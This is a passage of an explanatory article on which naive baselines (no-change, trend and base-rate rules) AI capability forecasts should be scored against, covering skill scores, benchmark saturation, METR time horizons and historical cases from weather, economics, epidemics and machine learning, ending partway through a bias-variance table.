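# Which naive baselines should AI capability forecasts be required to beat?

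## What is a naive baseline, and what counts as beating it?

A naive baseline is a forecast made with a fixed, simple rule and used as the standard other forecasts must beat. The rule might be that nothing will change, or that a trend will continue. Anyone can apply such a rule in a minute, knowing only a few past values of whatever is being forecast. An expert, survey or computer model that does worse has therefore added nothing to the rule, however good the reasoning looked. Meteorologists and economists routinely make this comparison. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) can make it too, whether they are predicting the best system's score on a test, how much AI companies will earn, or when machines will be able to do all the work that people do.

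*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) shows why the comparison matters. It collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question asked for the best score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from real projects on GitHub. The median answer was 88%. The actual best score was 80.9%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The median forecast was about 7 points too high, which Epoch AI judged "fairly close".

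But to judge whether a forecast was close, we need to compare its error with another, such as the error of a simple rule. Epoch AI gives 55% as the best score at the time of the forecast. Someone who assumed no progress and predicted 55% would have missed by 26 points, so the median forecaster did far better.

The starting value is in dispute. Binksmith and colleagues note that the record rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024, while the survey was open. That month OpenAI also announced its o3 model with a reported score of 71.7%, but the organisers did not count it because it was the best of five attempts at each problem. The no-progress rule is off by 19 points if it starts from 62%, but by only 9 if it starts from 71.7%, which almost eliminates the forecasters' advantage.

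On the same benchmark, a forecast that misses by a similar amount can also fail to beat the baseline. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the best actual score at 74.5%. The prediction was off by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5.

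### The simple rules

Suppose a forecaster has a series of yearly values. The first value is F, the latest is L, n is the number of years between them, and h is the number of years ahead being forecast.

The **no-change forecast**, also known as persistence, is the rule that the latest value will still hold at the target date:

forecast = L

For a yes-or-no question, the same rule is to forecast that the current situation will continue. If no company has yet done something, the forecast is that none will have done it by the deadline.

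The **trend forecast** is the rule that a quantity will go on changing at its past average rate. On a plain scale it adds the same amount every year:

forecast = L + h × (L − F)/n

This is the line through the first and last points, extended. Everything in between drops out of the formula. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the rule multiplies by the same factor every year instead:

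forecast = L × (L/F)^(h/n)

The logarithmic version suits quantities that double at regular intervals, but it can go badly wrong for a percentage that can't exceed 100. Both versions depend on how far back the forecaster looks. A plain trend forecast based only on the 7-point rise on SWE-bench Verified in December 2024 would have given 146% for the end of 2025.

A **base rate** is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of similar past cases. If it happened in k cases out of n:

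forecast probability = k/n

When the question is how long something will take, the baseline forecast is how long it typically took in similar past cases. For example, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* states that benchmarks tend to reach their useful limit within one to three years. A person who knows nothing else about a new benchmark can forecast the same for it. The arithmetic is trivial, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar.

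*Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of a standard forecasting textbook, notes that one of these rules is sometimes the best method available. In other cases, a new method has to be compared with them.

### Numbers and distributions

Two of the rules above produce a single number, but many serious forecasts are probability distributions, which spread 100% of the probability over the possible outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that a value stays below 15 and a 20% chance that it passes 40. A baseline can also be a distribution. The usual method is to centre a bell curve on the rule's number and set its width from the errors the rule would have made on past data. For the no-change forecast, the width grows with the square root of the time ahead, so a four-year forecast is twice as wide as a one-year forecast.

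This matters because a baseline with a sensible spread can be considerably harder to beat than its central estimate alone, as one case in the worked example below shows.

### Scoring a forecast

When a forecast is a single number, the natural measure is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. For several questions, the measure is the mean of these errors. A common alternative is to square each error before averaging, which makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

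For a probability on a yes-or-no question, the standard measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). One question in the 2024–25 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' autonomy from low to medium during 2025. The median forecast was 65% and OpenAI did raise it, so the score is (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12. A coin-flip forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A no-change forecast that gives a new rating zero probability scores 1, so the no-change rule works better as a baseline for events if it gives change a small probability.

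The usual score for a forecast that gives a full distribution over a number is the continuous ranked probability score. It compares two curves. The forecast's curve gives, for every value, the probability that the outcome is at or below that value. The outcome's curve is a step that is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there on. The score adds up the squared gap between the curves across all values, so lower is better. As *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) sets out, the score also equals the average distance between the outcome and random draws from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws.

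Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 70 and 80, and the outcome is 72. The distances to the outcome are 2 and 8, which average 5. Two random draws from the forecast differ by 10 half the time and by 0 otherwise, which also averages 5, and half of that is 2.5. The score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If the forecaster had given only the midpoint, 75, the score would have been 3. For a single number, the score is the absolute error, so a distribution can be compared with a single number in the same units.

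Both of these measures for probabilities are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Without that property, a scoring system would reward people for reporting probabilities they don't believe.

### The skill score

None of the measures so far contains a baseline. The skill score puts it in:

skill score = 1 − S/S_ref

S is the forecast's error by any of the measures above, and S_ref is the baseline's error on the same questions. A perfect forecast scores 1. Zero means no gain over the baseline, as *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) explains for wind forecasts, and a negative score means the baseline was more accurate. On the SWE-bench Verified question, the survey's median has a skill score of 0.73 against no change from 55%, and 0.23 against no change from 71.7%. The *AI 2027* prediction scores −3.2.

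The skill score has defects, and Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues against using it for probability forecasts. One of his objections is that a perfect score requires knowing the outcome in advance, which is usually impossible. A score of 0.3 might be close to the best anyone could do, but readers couldn't tell this from the score alone.

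A more practical problem is bias in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasters whose errors come from the same bell curve. With squared errors and N questions, the skill score of one against the other averages 1 − N/(N − 2) rather than zero. For 50 questions that is −0.04, which hardly matters. For 5 questions it is −0.67, so a forecaster exactly as good as the baseline will look much worse on average. The bias arises because the score divides by the baseline's error, which is occasionally tiny by chance and makes the ratio very large. The plain difference between the two errors has no such bias, and Wheatcroft prefers it. Since the survey had just five benchmark questions, anyone who scores it with the ratio should report the errors as well.

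*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) adds that skill scores are in general improper, even if the measure inside them is proper. The reason is again the baseline's error in the denominator. It gives the most weight to outcomes where the baseline would do well, so a forecaster who wants the best expected ratio has a motive to shift their forecast towards the baseline. This matters mainly in contests where people know they will be scored by the ratio. For judging old forecasts made without this rule in mind, the skill score remains the quickest way to compare a forecast with a baseline.

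### Errors on different scales

Errors also cannot be meaningfully averaged across questions that use different units. In the 2024–25 survey, four of the benchmarks ran from 0 to 100%, while RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, used a scale on which a human expert's reference solution scores 1. The median forecast missed by 0.03 on RE-Bench and by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

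The obvious remedy is to express each error as a percentage of the outcome, and it breaks down whenever the outcome is zero or close to it. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, show this on ordinary data, including Walt Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant in large containers. Several measures that textbooks recommended came out infinite or undefined. Their own proposal, the mean absolute scaled error, was the only one in their comparison that worked on all three of their example series:

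scaled error = mean absolute error of the forecast ÷ mean absolute error of one-step no-change forecasts on the past data

The denominator is the average size of past changes from one year to the next (or one month to the next, depending on the data). A value of 2 means that the forecast's errors were about twice that size. Because the denominator always measures changes over a single step, a forecast for five years ahead can score well above 1 and still be much better than assuming no change over those five years.

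### A worked example

On an invented benchmark, the best score at the end of five successive years was 20, 30, 38, 50 and 60%. An analyst studies the newest systems and forecasts 76% for the end of the sixth year. The actual best score is 72%.

The no-change forecast is 60. The plain trend forecast is 70, because the score rose 40 points in four years, or 10 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the trend forecast is 79, because the score tripled in those four years, a factor of about 1.32 a year. The past yearly changes were 10, 8, 12 and 10 points, so the denominator of the scaled error is 10.

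| Forecast | Value | Absolute error | Scaled error | Analyst's skill score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Trend, plain scale | 70 | 2 | 0.2 | −1.00 |
| Trend, logarithmic scale | 79 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Analyst | 76 | 4 | 0.4 | – |

The analyst can truthfully report an error two-thirds smaller than the baseline's, while a critic who picks a different baseline can truthfully say that the same forecast's error was twice the baseline's. Even two people who agree that a trend is the right standard can reach opposite verdicts if one draws it on a linear scale and the other on a logarithmic one. For the test to be fair, the baseline therefore has to be chosen before the result is known.

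The analyst's skill score drops from 0.67 to 0.46 when the no-change baseline is a distribution instead of the single number 60. A bell curve centred on 60, with a standard deviation of 10.1 to match past yearly moves, has a continuous ranked probability score of 7.46 when the outcome is 72, while the single number has an error of 12. Both versions of the baseline predict no change on average.

One outcome is also very little evidence, because a few points of luck can turn a clear defeat into a clear win. If the score had ended at 75 instead of 72, the plain trend would have been off by 5 points and the analyst by 1, giving the analyst a skill score of 0.8.

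### What AI forecasts measure

AI forecasts most often target scores on single benchmarks, which soon reach **saturation**. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI explains that a score near 0% or near 100% corresponds to a wide range of abilities. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives two recent examples, reporting that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Once a benchmark is saturated, the no-change forecast is nearly unbeatable, because a record of 98% can rise by only 2 points and cannot fall. Whether another forecast beats the no-change forecast on a saturated benchmark therefore shows nothing about its quality.

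**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It doesn't directly measure what the model can do. Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic scale because the numbers are very large and differ so much between models.

The **time horizon**, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, mostly by paying them to do it. It then runs the AI on the tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. The tasks come mainly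 from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure does not cover office work in general. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January 2026 version of the test, which has 228 tasks.

The logarithmic trend forecast applies most naturally to time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. Cotra (2026) applies this trend in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and a little less than two doublings a year would have brought it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for the possible speed-up and made her median 24 hours, with a 20% chance of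 less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She used her own judgement to make a small adjustment to a naive forecast, so a fair test would measure whether the adjustment improved it.

A one-year forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. A five-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 16 hours after twelve months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best models' horizon at about a working week. At that pace, a five-hour horizon would reach 50 hours in twelve months.

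It is less clear how precisely anyone can score such forecasts. The next model that Cotra discusses, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval contains both the trend forecast and her whole range of 15 to 40. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update has more long tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

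The **Epoch Capabilities Index** is meant to get around saturation. It combines many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's overview, into one number per model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several benchmarks, and it rates a model higher for doing well on the harder ones. The scale has no ceiling, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1.

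When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. As long as that holds, extrapolating the trend in the index itself is nearly equivalent to extrapolating the trend in the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in, so a model's value can shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. A forecaster who is 2 points off should therefore check that the starting value and the outcome come from the same fit.

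## Where have elaborate forecasts lost to simple ones?

Meteorologists and economists began comparing forecasts with naive baselines because elaborate methods kept losing to them. In one of the earliest cases, in 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported on three months of his tornado forecasts. He had issued 2,803, each for one district and part of a day, and 96.6% were correct. Critics soon pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. That rule would have made 51 errors, one for each tornado that occurred, compared with Finley's 95.

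This was a little unfair to Finley, who had correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, since a rule that never warns anyone is useless to a farmer. He lost on the percentage of correct forecasts, which was the measure he had used to report his success. It is a poor measure for rare events, because nearly all of the correct answers come from days when nothing happens.

### Weather

Meteorologists settled on two standard baselines. One is persistence, which predicts no change. The other is climatology, a kind of base rate, which predicts the long-run average for the place and time of year.

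The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1992 when each of them is harder to beat. Let r be the correlation between today's departure from the long-run average and the departure on the target day. If we measure squared errors in units of the weather's own variance, the expected errors are:

persistence: 2(1 − r)

climatology: 1

mixture of the two: 1 − r²

The mixture takes the long-run average and adds r times today's departure from it. When r is 0.8, the error is 0.4 for persistence, 1 for climatology and 0.36 for the mixture. When r is 0.3, the errors are 1.4, 1 and 0.91. Persistence beats climatology only if r is above 0.5, which is usually true only for forecasts a day or two ahead at most. A forecaster who claims skill over climatology for tomorrow, or over persistence for next week, has therefore chosen the easier baseline. The mixture is never worse than either and takes almost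 no computation.

Weather forecasts clearly beat all three for about a week. Most come from computer simulations of the atmosphere that start from millions of fresh measurements. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that the practical limit for predicting day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes was about ten days, and that better measurements and models could add perhaps five more. Further out, the long-run average is very hard to beat for the weather on a particular day.

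### Economic models

In the late 1960s, economists from the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania built a very large model of the US economy. It had separate blocks of equations for housing, wages, consumption and banking, and different graduate students wrote many of them. Its builders considered it a major achievement when an eight-year simulation stayed reasonably close to the observed data.

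Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, compared the model's one-quarter-ahead predictions with those of much smaller equations. Each small equation predicted one variable, such as output or unemployment, from only its own past values. In the quarters after the fitting period, the small equations did better overall. They contained no economics, but they were not quite naive baselines, because Nelson had to estimate their weights from data.

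In *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Diebold (1997) describes Nelson's paper as a classic among several from the early 1970s that found simple extrapolations often forecast the economy just as well as the large models. Diebold lists this finding as one reason for the large models' decline, along with theoretical objections and the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s.

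The firms that ran the models still sold forecasts from them, but they adjusted the output by hand first, and customers were paying largely for the forecasters' judgement. The economist Ray Fair later noted that, for two of the best-known models, the adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the models' own output, even when the models had the true values of their outside inputs.

### Exchange rates

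Exchange rates are a well-known example from economics. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three leading models of what moves the dollar, and they failed to beat a forecast of no change, which economists call a random walk. The models used differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one also used trade balances.

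Meese and Rogoff ran a backtest, which fits a forecasting rule to data up to a past date and scores it on later data. They used monthly data from March 1973, when exchange rates began to float, to June 1981. They first fitted each model to the data up to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's value one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added one month of data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this to the end of the data. They did this for the dollar against the German mark, British pound and Japanese yen, and against a weighted average of currencies.

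Meese and Rogoff also gave the theories a large advantage. A forecaster predicting the exchange rate a year ahead would first have to guess next year's money supply and interest rates, but they used the actual later values instead. This ruled out the explanation that the theories were right and only their inputs were hard to predict.

In the main comparison, no model had a lower error than the no-change forecast except the market's forward rate, which narrowly beat it for the mark at twelve months. The table gives the errors for the dollar against the mark in a version of the test that used price levels instead of money supplies. The errors are root mean squares (the square root of the average squared error) and are roughly percentages.

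| Forecast | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.17 | 8.71 | 12.98 |
| Frenkel–Bilson model | 3.31 | 9.78 | 15.25 |
| Dornbusch–Frankel model | 3.78 | 11.28 | 16.89 |
| Hooper–Morton model | 3.68 | 10.51 | 17.52 |

At twelve months, the three theories had skill scores between −0.17 and −0.35. A trend forecast generally did no better. It was slightly more accurate than a no-change forecast for the pound at six and twelve months, but much less accurate for the yen and the weighted average.

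The no-change forecast was also inaccurate, with a typical error of 18.3% for the yen at twelve months. One purely statistical method beat it on the yen at six and twelve months, and one theory-based forecast beat it on the weighted average at twelve months. With so many combinations of methods, currencies and horizons, these few wins could easily be luck.

Economists have been replying to Meese and Rogoff for forty years. In *Was It Real?* (1985), the pair themselves found that exchange rate models did "somewhat less badly" in the Reagan years. Engel, Mark and West argue in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* that beating a random walk is too strict a test of a theory, because traders already build their expectations into today's price, so even a correct theory might predict little of the next change. They also show that the models forecast better when economists pool data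 from many countries and forecast further ahead.

Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published comparisons between an exchange-rate model and the no-change forecast. On average, the model's error was 4% larger. Simple linear models did best when they assumed that exchange rates drift towards the level at which goods cost the same in both countries. Nonlinear models and large structural ones did around 5 to 6% worse than plain linear models, with other features held equal. Models did slightly better at longer horizons.

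The theories fit more recent data better. In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2024) repeated the backtest with a model that also includes measures of global financial stress. The model failed in the early decades, but in later ones it clearly explained changes that the random walk could not. For most major currencies since 1999, it accounts for between 25% and 40% of the variation in monthly changes. Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to central banks' commitment to inflation targets, which they say made currencies respond more regularly to economic news. These results support the theory more than they support forecasting, since the model explains each month's change with data from the same month. The statistical test also adjusts for noise in a model's estimated weights, so a model can pass it without having a smaller error than the random walk.

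### Inflation

Central banks have long forecast inflation using the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) tested a textbook version of the curve, two more refined versions and the Federal Reserve's own forecasts against the rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. On data from the previous 15 years, none was more accurate than the rule. The forecasts were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

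Elaborate forecasts sometimes lost by a wide margin. Atkeson and Ohanian tried 264 variants of the Phillips curve. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson report that the ratio of a variant's error to the simple rule's ranged from 0.99 to 1.94, so the best variant's error was 1% smaller than the rule's, and the worst variant's was nearly twice as large.

Earlier studies had missed this partly because they used a weaker baseline. They usually compared forecasts with an autoregression, an equation that predicts inflation from a weighted sum of its own recent changes. In earlier work, Stock and Watson had found that a forecast based on unemployment had an error 11% smaller than the autoregression's in 1970–1983 and 1% larger in 1984–1996. The no-change rule was considerably more accurate than the autoregression in the later period, so a forecast that only roughly matched the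 autoregression was less accurate than the no-change rule.

The choice of years mattered just as much. The no-change rule did badly between 1979 and 1983, when inflation soared and then collapsed, and Phillips curve forecasts beat it. Stock and Watson later ran 192 forecasting procedures on US data from 1953 to 2008. They concluded that the Phillips curve's performance is "episodic", meaning that it improves forecasts in some periods, such as the late 1990s in their data, and worsens them in others. They suspect that a forecaster who learned that unemployment was about to jump by two points would probably lower the inflation forecast, regardless of the Phillips curve's average record.

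This is also much less evidence than the number of variants suggests. Stock and Watson point out that the years from 1990 to 2003 contain only 14 one-year forecasts that do not overlap, so much of the elaborate forecasts' apparent defeat could be chance. A baseline can also look good through luck or selection. Two economists found that a constant forecast of 2% beat the no-change rule two years ahead between 1995 and 2007, but they chose the 2% after seeing the data.

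Stock and Watson describe a comparison covering 1985 to 2002 in which surveys that asked people about future inflation nearly always beat the best equation based on past inflation alone. One possible reason is that professional forecasters notice a change in the economy before it affects the equation's forecasts.

### The Makridakis competitions

All the economic tests above rest on a few series, whereas the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis tested many methods on large collections of series. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 business and economic series and found that simple methods did well compared with sophisticated ones. Many statisticians did not believe it, and some blamed the result on the pair's lack of expertise. Makridakis therefore invited experts to apply their preferred methods in forecasting competitions. The first competition, published in 1982, used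 1,001 series, and the third, published in 2000, used 3,003. Both led to the conclusion that statistically sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.

The fourth competition, M4, took place in 2018 with 100,000 time series. Forecasts covered six years for yearly series, for example, and 18 months for monthly ones. The main baseline was an average of three versions of exponential smoothing, a method that forecasts from past values and gives the most weight to recent ones. A simpler baseline was the no-change forecast, adjusted for the season.

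The six entries that used only machine learning all lost to the average of the three smoothing methods, and five of them also lost to the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. But the winner, Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained across many series, and his error was nearly 10% below the main baseline's. The runner-up used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each of several standard statistical methods. Six entries are too few to show that machine learning forecasts poorly in general, and many M4 series were short and unrelated to one another, which gives a flexible model little to learn from.

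The data in the fifth competition, M5, suited machine learning much better. In 2020 Walmart supplied daily sales of thousands of products in ten stores, along with prices and a calendar of events. Entrants had to forecast sales for the next 28 days at every level, from a single product in one store to the whole group, 42,840 series in all. The top entries relied mostly on machine learning, particularly large collections of decision trees trained on many products at once. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best simple baseline, again a form of exponential smoothing.

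Most other entrants lost to simple forecasts. Of 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat the no-change forecast, 35.8% beat a forecast that repeated the last week of sales, and only 7.5% beat the best simple baseline, exponential smoothing. The contest was open to anyone, and many teams were surely beginners or put in little work, so these figures understate what a serious team could do. Even so, using the same kind of method as the winners did not guarantee that a team would beat exponential smoothing.

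### Political judgement

The best-known test of human experts is in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock, a psychologist, asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to forecast events over roughly two decades. A typical question had three possible outcomes: no change, more of something (such as growth or repression), or less of it. The experts gave a probability for each. Some forecasts were for a year or two ahead, and others for five or ten.

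Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with several simple rules. One gave each outcome the same probability. Others extrapolated from base rates or from the most recent rate of change. The experts did only slightly better than the equal-probability rule and worse than the extrapolation rules. Formal statistical models did much better than both the experts and the simple rules. Experts forecast no more accurately in their own specialty than well-read outsiders did. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves were clearly better than those with one big theory, but they also failed to beat the extrapolation rules.

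The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were unusually hard. Tetlock had left out questions that the experts would have found too easy, and those are the ones on which experts would most clearly outperform an uninformed guesser. This is a good defence of experts in general, but it does less to explain why they lost to extrapolation rules, which were tested on the same questions. Tetlock's later tournaments identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, but those tournaments mainly compared forecasters with one another and with the average of a crowd.

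### Epidemics

In 2009 Google researchers published a method for estimating flu levels from web searches, which became the service Google Flu Trends. Its estimates were available almost at once, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness after a delay of about two weeks. Google Flu Trends' developers had chosen, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some of the terms almost certainly matched by chance.

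*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. It was also less accurate than a forecast built from CDC figures that were already weeks old. The average absolute error, in percentage points of all doctor visits, was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for the CDC-based forecast. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information. Google's mistake was to leave out the official figures, which were available to anyone.

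Epidemiologists used baselines from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week from dozens of teams. The hub's baseline predicted no change in weekly deaths, with a spread based on the size of past weekly changes. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, a similar project, also used a no-change baseline.

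Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 of the US models in 55 places over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The main forecasts were for one to four weeks ahead. About a third of the models did no better than the baseline. This is a poor showing because nearly all the models used reported cases, which rise and fall a few weeks before deaths do, and the baseline ignored them.

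The combined forecast, which merged all eligible models each week, was more accurate than any one of them. Its error was roughly 40% below the baseline's. Combining the models removed the need to choose one, and nobody could have known in advance which to trust because their accuracy varied greatly from week to week and from place to place.

### Machine learning research

Simple models have also beaten elaborate ones in machine learning. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, became popular around 2020 for long-range forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Zeng and colleagues compared several leading transformer designs with a linear model they called "embarrassingly simple". This single-layer model predicts each future value as a weighted sum of recent past values and can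 train in minutes. Across nine standard datasets, it had lower errors than the transformers in nearly every comparison, often by 20% or more.

The tests also included the no-change forecast, which did badly on electricity and traffic data, where there are strong daily and weekly cycles. But it beat all the transformers by a wide margin on a dataset of exchange rates. Meese and Rogoff had reported a similar result for exchange-rate models nearly forty years earlier. Researchers had been using the dataset to rank their models without first checking how the no-change forecast performed on it.

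Zeng and colleagues noted that the linear model has little capacity and struggles when a series abruptly changes its behaviour. Within months, other researchers published PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments. It generally beat the linear model on the same data, but the gains were small. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) describes the advantage of deep models over linear ones as often marginal. It also proves that several popular linear models, each promoted as better than the others, are essentially the same model. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) reports that transformers and language models still struggle to beat linear baselines, and gives a mathematical argument for why. For series in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise, it identifies limits on how well the transformers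 it analyses can represent that rule.

A similar dispute is under way in biology. Researchers can switch off a gene in a cell, or boost it, and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. There are too many genes and pairs of genes to test them all, so laboratories have trained neural networks to predict the results. These are predictions of experiments rather than of the future, but the same question about baselines applies. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules and found that none of the models did better. Five of the seven were foundation models, large networks trained on data from a great many cells.

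The models had looked much better in their original tests because of the baselines their developers chose. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one leading model, included a baseline that assumes altering a gene changes nothing. GEARS beat it, along with an earlier neural network and a method that passes effects along a map of gene interactions. *Systema* used a different baseline, which predicts that every alteration will have the average effect of all the alterations already tested. For a pair of genes, it averages the two single effects. Across ten datasets, these averages performed about as well as GEARS and two other models. Many alterations affect cells in similar ways, so the average captures much of the response that the no-change baseline misses entirely.

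Wong, Hill and Moccia, at the drug company Pfizer, also beat the best deep-learning models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extended the result to a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known treatment.

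Defenders of foundation models mainly dispute how error is measured. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* accepts that many comparisons favour the baselines. It also cites more recent comparisons that look for measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". A biologist who wants to know which few genes respond unusually may learn nothing from an average, even if its overall error is low. But researchers could easily keep trying measures until one favours the model, so the review recommends choosing the measure according to the intended use.

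### Where complexity paid

These cases became famous because the results were embarrassing, while elaborate models that beat simple rules as expected get little attention. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often elaborate forecasts lose. But they show that expertise, theory and computing power don't guarantee a better forecast than a simple rule, even in fields with good data and quick feedback.

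In most of these cases, the elaborate method looked good until someone tried a better baseline. Phillips curve forecasts matched an autoregression but did worse than assuming inflation would stay at last year's rate. GEARS beat the no-change forecast, but a simple average did as well as GEARS. The comparisons for inflation, exchange rates and transformers also show that the better method can change with the period, the forecast horizon or the arrival of a newer model, so one test rarely gives a lasting answer.

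Weather prediction is the clearest lasting success of elaborate forecasting. Its models use well-understood physics and new measurements every few hours, and forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. The winners of the M5 competition had thousands of related series and information about prices and events that the baselines did not use. Economists trying to predict inflation had a handful of quarterly series from an economy that kept changing, so they had to estimate far more than the data could support. Forecasters of technology costs are often in a similar position, and simple trend rules have done well there too.

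Elsewhere, the gains came largely from adding to a simple rule or from averaging. Smyl's winning entry in M4 added a neural network to exponential smoothing. The best flu estimate used search data to update the official figures. The COVID-19 hub averaged individually unreliable models, which canceled out some of their errors. In each case the forecasters kept what the simple method did well, and the elaborate part only had to improve on it.

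## Why do simple forecasts win, and how far can a trend line be trusted?

A forecaster can understand a quantity correctly and still predict it worse than someone who knows nothing about it and applies a simple rule. Any model contains numbers that the forecaster has to estimate from past data. With little data, errors in those estimates can reduce the forecast's accuracy more than the forecaster's understanding improves it.

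### How a wrong rule beats a right model

Statisticians split a forecast's expected squared error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

A forecaster could make the same forecast many times, each time using a different stretch of past data. Bias is how far those forecasts would miss on average, with misses in opposite directions cancelling out. Variance is how much they would change from one stretch of data to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the past.

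Suppose a quantity rises by 1 a year on average, and each year a random shock with a standard deviation of 3 also pushes it up or down. One analyst correctly assumes a steady trend, estimates it by averaging the last four yearly changes, and adds that estimate to the latest value. A second wrongly assumes there is no trend and forecasts no change. A third halves the first analyst's trend estimate before adding it to the latest value.

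| Forecast for one year ahead | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated trend | 0 | 2.25 | 9 | 11.25 |
| No change | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
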